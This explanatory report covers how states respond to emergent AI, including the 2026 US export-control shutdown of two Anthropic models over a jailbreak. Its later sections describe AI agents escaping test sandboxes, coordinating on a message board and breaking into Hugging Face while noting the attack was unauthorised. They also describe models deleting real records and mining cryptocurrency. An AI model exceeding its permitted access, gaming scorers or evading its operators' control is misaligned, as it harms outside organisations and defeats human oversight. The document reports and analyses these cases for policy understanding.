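# How governments would respond to a newly emergent artificial intelligence

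## What counts as an emergent AI, and what a state can do about it

An emergent AI is an artificial intelligence system with abilities or independent behaviour that its makers or the authorities did not expect. For example, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) may turn out to be far better at breaking into computer networks than officials had assumed. Companies also increasingly run their models as AI agents, which take actions by themselves, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. An agent can do things that nobody asked for.

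For a long time only planners and novelists worried about what a government would do with such a system. RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, began a programme on the subject in December 2023. Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that its guiding question is how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking across a wide variety of tasks. The question became practical in 2026, while people were still arguing about whether AGI had arrived.

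### Three situations

People who ask how a state would react to a new AI may mean any of three situations, and the state's position is very different in each.

One is a surprise release, in which a company announces or releases a model more capable than officials expected. The model does roughly what its makers want, it runs on machines they own or rent, and officials can call an executive at the company. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers, at the touch of a button. The closest real case is the US order that took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in 2026.

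Another is a straying agent: a company's own AI agent acts outside its permitted scope, while the company can still stop it. This has happened repeatedly. The best-known instance is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then went through its own records and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the real systems of three organisations. After a fourth incident came to light, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe. (A Claude model was thus checking the conduct of Claude models, which is a reason for some caution.)

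The testers in all four cases had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so some of this looks like a mistake about where the boundary lay. The Hindustan Times' November 2026 overview, *‘Significant loss of control’*, partly supports that reading. It describes one model that reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records there. Another read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. Similar behaviour had also appeared before last summer. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency and open unauthorised connections to outside servers.

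The last of the three is an ownerless AI, software that copies itself across networks with no owner in control of it. No case had been confirmed by early December 2026. Anthropic stressed in October that no fully autonomous, self-replicating AI yet existed, according to *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

Straying agents and ownerless ones are harder to tell apart than those labels suggest, and the term "rogue AI" blurs the distinction further. Strictly, a rogue AI acts both against its operators' intentions and outside their control. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Techdirt, 2026) objected to using the word for the incidents of that summer, calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. The objection is reasonable, since most of those agents were working on a test their own company had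 set them.

Loss of control is the broader term, and means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct or stop it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for failures of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A United Nations scientific panel's September 2026 report, as summarised by the Hindustan Times, sets a lower bar, requiring only that humans cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop the system. Under this definition, an agent that its company halts only after several days could qualify. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, against a previous peak of 10.5 in March. The number of reports depends on how many people are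 looking for incidents as well as on what the agents do.

### How near an ownerless AI is

Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench tests for the UK's AI Security Institute, list four abilities that an AI needs together to spread by itself: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), installing the copy on other computers, and persisting there for long periods. The five models they tested, which were at the frontier then but are now well behind it, succeeded at many of the components but posed no credible threat of self-replication.

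Anthropic's security researchers published a more recent test on 12 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a very large model running on a separate server set up a much smaller model on all eight machines of a test network in four trials out of five. The researchers had deliberately left those machines open, and the large model was not copying itself. Small models could do parts of the job but not all of it. So far, only models too big for cheap household devices can complete it.

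It is uncertain how long that gap will last. According to 24 Chasa, Anthropic expected small models to reach comparable performance by about the end of 2026, but thought such software might need days to make each new copy. An AI using stolen data-centre computing would not face the same limit on size, but would presumably be easier to find and unplug.

*Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that a self-spreading AI program already exists as a research prototype, which its makers presented as a way to prepare for the threat. The AI Security Institute has also measured how long a cyber task AI systems can complete on their own. It first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and gains have been faster since, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control,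 Burnham warns*. Cyber skill is only one of the things an AI would need to escape, but it is the one growing fastest in the public record.

### The AI as an actor in its own right

Governments usually think of a new technology as something that people or states use. In a February 2025 paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND added the possibility that AI could act on its own. They list five national security problems that AGI would pose: decisive "wonder weapons", shifts in the balance of power, non-experts gaining the means to build weapons of mass destruction, "artificial entities", and instability as states race each other. Mitre based his Senate testimony the following month on the paper.

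Mitre describes an artificial entity as an AGI with enough autonomy and agency to count as "an independent actor on the global stage". His example is a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its confinement and operates across cyberspace. It might be misaligned, meaning it works in ways its designers or operators did not intend, and so could cause harm that nobody wanted. At the extreme, its objectives give it a reason to resist being turned off. Mitre does not estimate how likely this is.

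Progress on one of the five problems may undermine progress on others, as Mitre stressed in a June 2025 talk of the same title, which the research company NSI (2025) summarised. For example, a state that halts its best system for fear of losing control of it may leave a rival to build the wonder weapon first. In response to the testimony, the senators leaned towards racing rivals. The Washington Times (2025) reported that they had met privately with Cyber Command and two Pentagon technology offices before the hearing, and that Senator Mike Rounds came out insisting that the Pentagon work at once with private AI developers.

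Mitre and Predd's category is useful because it includes the AI itself among the things a security council may have to deal with. But ownership may matter more than agency in predicting what a state can do. A sophisticated agent in a company's data centre has a great deal of agency, but officials can contact the company, which can shut it down. They may have no owner to contact about a fairly simple program that spreads from device to device, even if it has very little agency.

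### What a state can do

The options below run from mild to severe, with negotiation set apart at the end because it can accompany any of the others.

| Option | Knowledge | Legal power | Technical means | Cooperation by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | What warning signs to look for | Little, unless the data are private | Testing staff, network monitoring | Needed for a look inside the model |
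| Demand information | Whom to ask, and for what | A reporting duty or a power to compel answers | Staff who can check the answers | Honest answers |
| Restrict access | Which abilities are dangerous, and who has them | Export control, market rules or contract terms | Identity checks, limits on accounts | Needed for day-to-day enforcement |
| Take over or buy | Where the weights, computers and key staff are | A seizure law, or money and a willing seller | People able to run the system | Needed in practice, since staff can resign |
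| Order a shutdown | Every place where the system runs | A statute or emergency power | A working off switch | Needed, unless the state can cut the power itself |
| Attack the machines | Their location, and who is responsible | Authority for military or covert action | Cyber or physical weapons | None |
| Negotiate | What the other side wants | Authority to make promises | A channel of communication | Depends on who the other side is |

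Several of these measures already exist in some form. ITPro reports that the British government plans to make operators of essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, which is a demand for information. According to the Hindustan Times, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister proposed in September 2026 that the law should keep frontier models off the market if they fail safety and control tests. The newspaper also reports that India's central bank has drafted guidance under which banks would have to be able to suspend or deactivate their models, with a kill switch if necessary. The Indian draft addresses a practical weakness of shutdown orders, which work only if somebody has already built a way to turn the system off. A less drastic option is containment, which means limiting what a system can reach or affect while it keeps running.

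Knowledge is the requirement officials are most likely to lack. At least eight American systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026). Microsoft 365 went down partly because of a software bug from July, and a flood of network traffic on ageing equipment led the aviation authorities to stop takeoffs nationwide. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information linking the outages to a malicious actor, as Business Today's *CIA and ODNI hit by cyber breach, unclassified data affected* reports, but several federal agencies disclosed real intrusions in the same period. An official would have had trouble telling a rogue AI from a run of unrelated faults and ordinary intrusions. A state has to find out who or what caused an attack before it can use any response that needs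 a target.

The companies hold much of the missing knowledge. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk of rogue agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 with the participation of all four (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). But even the companies may not see enough. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind the systems' capabilities, although companies moved quickly to lock their agents down after the summer's incidents.

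If an AI has no owner, the options in the middle of the table are unavailable, because nobody can answer a demand for information, sell the system or obey an order to stop it. The state can still watch the AI, attack it or try to negotiate with it. It can also try to contain the AI, but that depends on thousands of people who own infected machines and had no part in making it. 24 Chasa reports that Anthropic expects device makers and internet providers would have to work together to fight such software, because it would have no single point of control.

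Negotiation can mean talks with the company, with another government, or with the AI itself. Talks with a company or a government are ordinary politics, but a deal with an AI would require officials to know the system's goals, to have something it values, and to have some reason to think it would keep its side of the deal. RAND researchers have recently moved a little towards this idea, though still well short of a deal with a particular system. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) names two preconditions for benefiting from AI: arrangements for humans and AI to coexist while humans keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture stable enough for people to build those arrangements.

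### Who would act

In the United States the decision would go to the president through the National Security Council (NSC), which brings together the heads of the main security departments. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, accordingly modelled their RAND crisis exercises on a meeting of the NSC's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that recommends a course of action. Below that level the work divides roughly as follows:

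- The Department of Homeland Security, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and other essential systems to defend themselves and recover.
- The FBI investigates intrusions at home and gathers evidence for attribution.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects intelligence on foreign networks, and Cyber Command, its military partner, can attack them.
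- The Department of Commerce administers export controls, the legal restrictions on giving a technology to foreign persons or countries, and houses the government's small AI testing centre.

In October 2026, President Trump added a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force*, 2026). Its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The name follows an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). The force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, and its tasks include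 reviewing how companies report AI incidents. Clayton said he worried that "the risk of not being first is high".

Britain's main technical body is the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but does not regulate them. The National Cyber Security Centre handles serious cyberattacks. The institute has about eight times the budget of its American equivalent, which gets some $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the AI Act lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the member states, which remain responsible for their own national security. China's nearest counterparts are the Cyberspace Administration, which vets public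 AI services, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the ministries of Public Security and State Security.

It is unclear what would prompt any of these bodies to act. CISA's draft national response plan rates cyberattacks on a six-level scale from White to Black, according to *Inside the U.S. Plan for a 'Black' Level Cyberattack*, from the security newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026). Black means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no comparable threshold for loss of control of an AI. An AI that had escaped its operators but not yet caused damage might rank near the bottom of CISA's scale, even though it would be easiest to stop at that point.

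## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government forced a widely used commercial AI model offline for the first time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order covered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and stayed in force for 18 days. Officials acted because they feared that people, especially foreign spies, would use the models to break into computer systems, not because an AI had escaped its developer's control.

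### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to offer it to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in software, including open-source code that human experts had studied for decades, and could combine several flaws into a working attack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it first to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before hackers had anything comparable. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June, when the company announced about 150 more members.

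Officials worried about the growing membership. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 additional organisations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one addition was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

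Also on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would then decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Trump specified that nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence or prior approval for releasing an AI model, so ten days before Lutnick's letter, official policy was that a company did not need permission.

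Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A source on Anthropic's side made a weaker claim in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the company had notified the government several times and nobody had objected.

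### The letter of 12 June

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, although Herrera and Nolan report that he also expressed concern about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. Amazon was an odd source for the complaint because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials with complaints that evening and the next morning.

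The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's source described a 1 p.m. call in which officials cited a "national security threat" without giving details and allowed the company 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote in a post quoted by the Miami Herald that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused." Amodei maintained that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify a recall. Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

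### How a ban on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter rather than ordering a shutdown. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports, and it does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letters also need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that no interagency review had taken place (S&P Global, 2026).

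Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk but did not explain why he believed it existed. Although the regulation concerns particular countries, he required a licence, as quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

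The words "wherever located" matter because of a rule about deemed exports. Under US law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it. The rule usually applies to foreign engineers in American laboratories. Under it, letting a French programmer in Ohio use Fable 5 counted as an export, and so did letting Anthropic's own foreign employees use it.

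Commerce also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export of that model, which was the weakest part of its legal argument. Fable 5 runs on a server, so users receive its answers but never the model. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order within weeks, which left a court less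 reason to settle the question.

The order took effect at once, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Even checking passports would have misclassified some users, since export law does not count green-card holders as foreign persons. Many people also reached the models indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned firms that sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents might be sending requests to Fable 5 on behalf of foreign staff. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

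Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the US has long controlled software exports. The order was new because it took rules for the transfer of identifiable items and applied them to a service that anyone can use at any moment.

### The terms on which the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by the Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts say no developer knows how to build. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access.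 Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. It also notes that he addressed the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than Amodei.

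Anthropic gave more detail in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The price was that Fable 5 would refuse more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
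- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- help in developing a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

It began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. In June, neither governments nor companies had an agreed way to tell an alarming jailbreak from a trivial one.

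Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the order.

### The jailbreak and the classified systems

Press reports often conflate Amazon's claim that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards with Senator Mark Warner's claim that Mythos had got into classified government systems within hours. Tom's Hardware, for example, presented Warner's statement as helping to explain the ban.

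Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it produced code showing how to exploit one. Nobody disputes these findings, but there is disagreement about how much they mattered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and did not mention exploit code. By the end of June, Anthropic had acknowledged the code and tried to repeat the results with other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

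These tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a network would ask. Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it, but Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

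Warner made his claim on 11 June, in an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, while arguing for mandatory testing of new models. Citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, he said the tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". An anonymous US official later confirmed part of the claim in an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested sensitive systems through Project Glasswing, and Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but cautioned that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

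Finding a vulnerability is less serious than breaking into a system, so the confirmed version is considerably milder than Warner's. On social media, Warner's claim grew into a story that an AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, wrote that the remark should not be read literally and that the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* traces how the quotation lost its context.

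The NSA's test was about what Mythos could do when authorised staff used it, and Amazon's report was about whether Fable 5's safeguards kept everyone else from using that power. The claims are related in that a gap in the safeguards matters more if the model behind them is very capable. But Sacks justified the order by the jailbreak and Kessler by the risk of the model spreading, and neither cited the NSA's test.

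### Why the government acted

The government says it issued the order because of security concerns. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. But when a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Senior officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

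There is decent evidence that the government's alarm was real. If the Post is right, the NSA wanted controls before Amazon had found anything. The administration could also have had reason for alarm even though weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. An official told Axios that it worried about models at or above the level of Mythos, and in such a model a small weakness found within two days could be a sign of larger ones. Anthropic itself had written that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic answers that any developer could say the same, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

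Critics suspected that the June order stemmed from a grudge over a contract dispute. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic, the first American company to receive that label, challenged it in court. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the June order. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether he was looking at "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

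In a roughly similar case, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June because the government had asked it to. Pressure on new models therefore went beyond Anthropic, although Anthropic was threatened with prosecution rather than sent a request. Politics could explain the difference, as could OpenAI's willingness to agree when Amodei did not.

The officials' use of export law is easier to explain than their motive for the order. According to Anthropic, they first demanded that the company take both models down, and turned to export law after it declined. No statute gave Commerce a general power to recall an AI model, and Trump had just disclaimed any licensing scheme. Export control was a power officials already had. It fitted their stated worry about foreign intelligence services, but American criminals can use a jailbreak as well as foreign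 ones can. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would create a dedicated shutdown power.

So the alarm looks genuine, and the order took a strange form because the government had no better tool. The quarrel with the Pentagon is the hardest explanation to test. It may have done the most harm on the Friday, when each side had only a few hours to decide whether to trust the other.

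Whatever the motive for the order, it put pressure on companies to cooperate with the "voluntary" framework. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government would get the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Five Democratic senators objected to this approach in a letter of 3 August (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). They asked which legal powers the administration meant to use in future, who would decide, and how a company could appeal.

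### Restricting the model while relying on it

During these months the government was also using Mythos to defend itself. Besides the joint tests of sensitive systems, the NSA used the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's software, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. It did so even though the supply-chain designation was supposed to keep Anthropic's products out of much of the government.

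In his executive order, Trump similarly told the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also set up a clearinghouse through which agencies and AI companies would find software flaws and distribute fixes. The exemption of 26 June followed the same approach, going to organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

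A state can consistently keep a powerful tool from its enemies while giving it to its own defenders, as states do with most weapons. The June order was too broad to do this, and for two weeks it took the models away from American defenders as well. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the administration that it was dangerous to remove the best defensive tools without a good reason. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, also lost access.

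Responding to the order, Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. The five senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on the US export blacklist had roughly doubled after the suspension. The share price could have risen for other reasons, but the worry about reliability is reasonable. A hospital in London could not have foreseen that it would lose its software on a Friday night because of a dispute in Washington.

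### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A European regulator had forced an AI service offline three years earlier. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order telling OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there.

| | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Privacy: no legal basis for training on personal data, too little information for users, false statements about people, no age checks | National security: possible use by foreign military intelligence, after a jailbreak |
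| Legal tool | European data protection law | Export-control letter to one company |
| Who lost access | Users in Italy | Users everywhere |
| Duration | About four weeks | 18 days |
| Terms of return | Privacy notices, a way to object to the use of one's data in training, age checks | A new classifier, early government access, reports of misuse |
| Afterwards | A €15 million fine in December 2024, which OpenAI said it would appeal | A standing right for Commerce to require a licence again |

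Lutnick settled his terms with Anthropic in private, while the Garante published the changes OpenAI had to make, with deadlines, in April 2023, so other companies could see what it expected of them. The Garante also had a law written for the kind of harm it alleged.

The Italian block also stayed inside Italy, because an internet address is a fair guide to a user's country, though some Italians got round it with software that disguises their location. No similar technical marker shows nationality, so an American order about foreigners affected Americans too. The Garante prohibited the processing of data, and Lutnick prohibited unlicensed exports. Neither written order required a shutdown, but each company decided that it could comply only by switching the service off.

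## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and how Washington responded

Eleven days after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and no human had instructed the agents to carry it out. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July. The government had forced two models offline in June because people might misuse them, but no published account describes a federal order to OpenAI.

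### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI says in its technical report that it had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Most of the later trouble came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

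Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service, and some found a way onto the internet. They got into Hugging Face using credentials left exposed online and software flaws that nobody had reported. They took more credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

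Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher published the best-known numbers on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

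METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. They had already worked out the flags by a shortcut, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions to their tasks.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment and that attacking it was probably unauthorised, but carried on anyway. This makes the case more worrying than Anthropic's incidents, where testers had told Claude it was in a simulation. Even so, OpenAI's agents had not acquired a goal of their own.

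The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that while drafting the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting in outsiders. The counts of agents and messages are probably about right because they rest on a nearly complete copy of the message board, but the conclusions about motive are less certain.

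### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to catch the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a short Reuters report by Rozen.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet | One internal OpenAI team |
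| 27 June | An alert reveals agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that someone has taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's security team, which rebuilds it; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which does not know whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure and says it has told law enforcement | The public |
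| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents active in its own systems | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 23 July | A White House official says that the president's technology adviser has had a briefing | The White House, at the latest |

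Hugging Face detected the attack, largely with its own AI tools. It could tell that an AI system was behind the intrusion but not which one. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on their own machines instead. A month earlier, officials had been pressing Anthropic for stricter safeguards of roughly this kind.

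Attribution took another week and involved some luck. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert two days later concerned OpenAI's internal network and led staff to a store of files containing Hugging Face credentials. When they passed these on, Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Hugging Face also said that the address of an OpenAI server had already appeared in its own investigation, although the address alone would not have shown whether OpenAI was the attacker or another victim.

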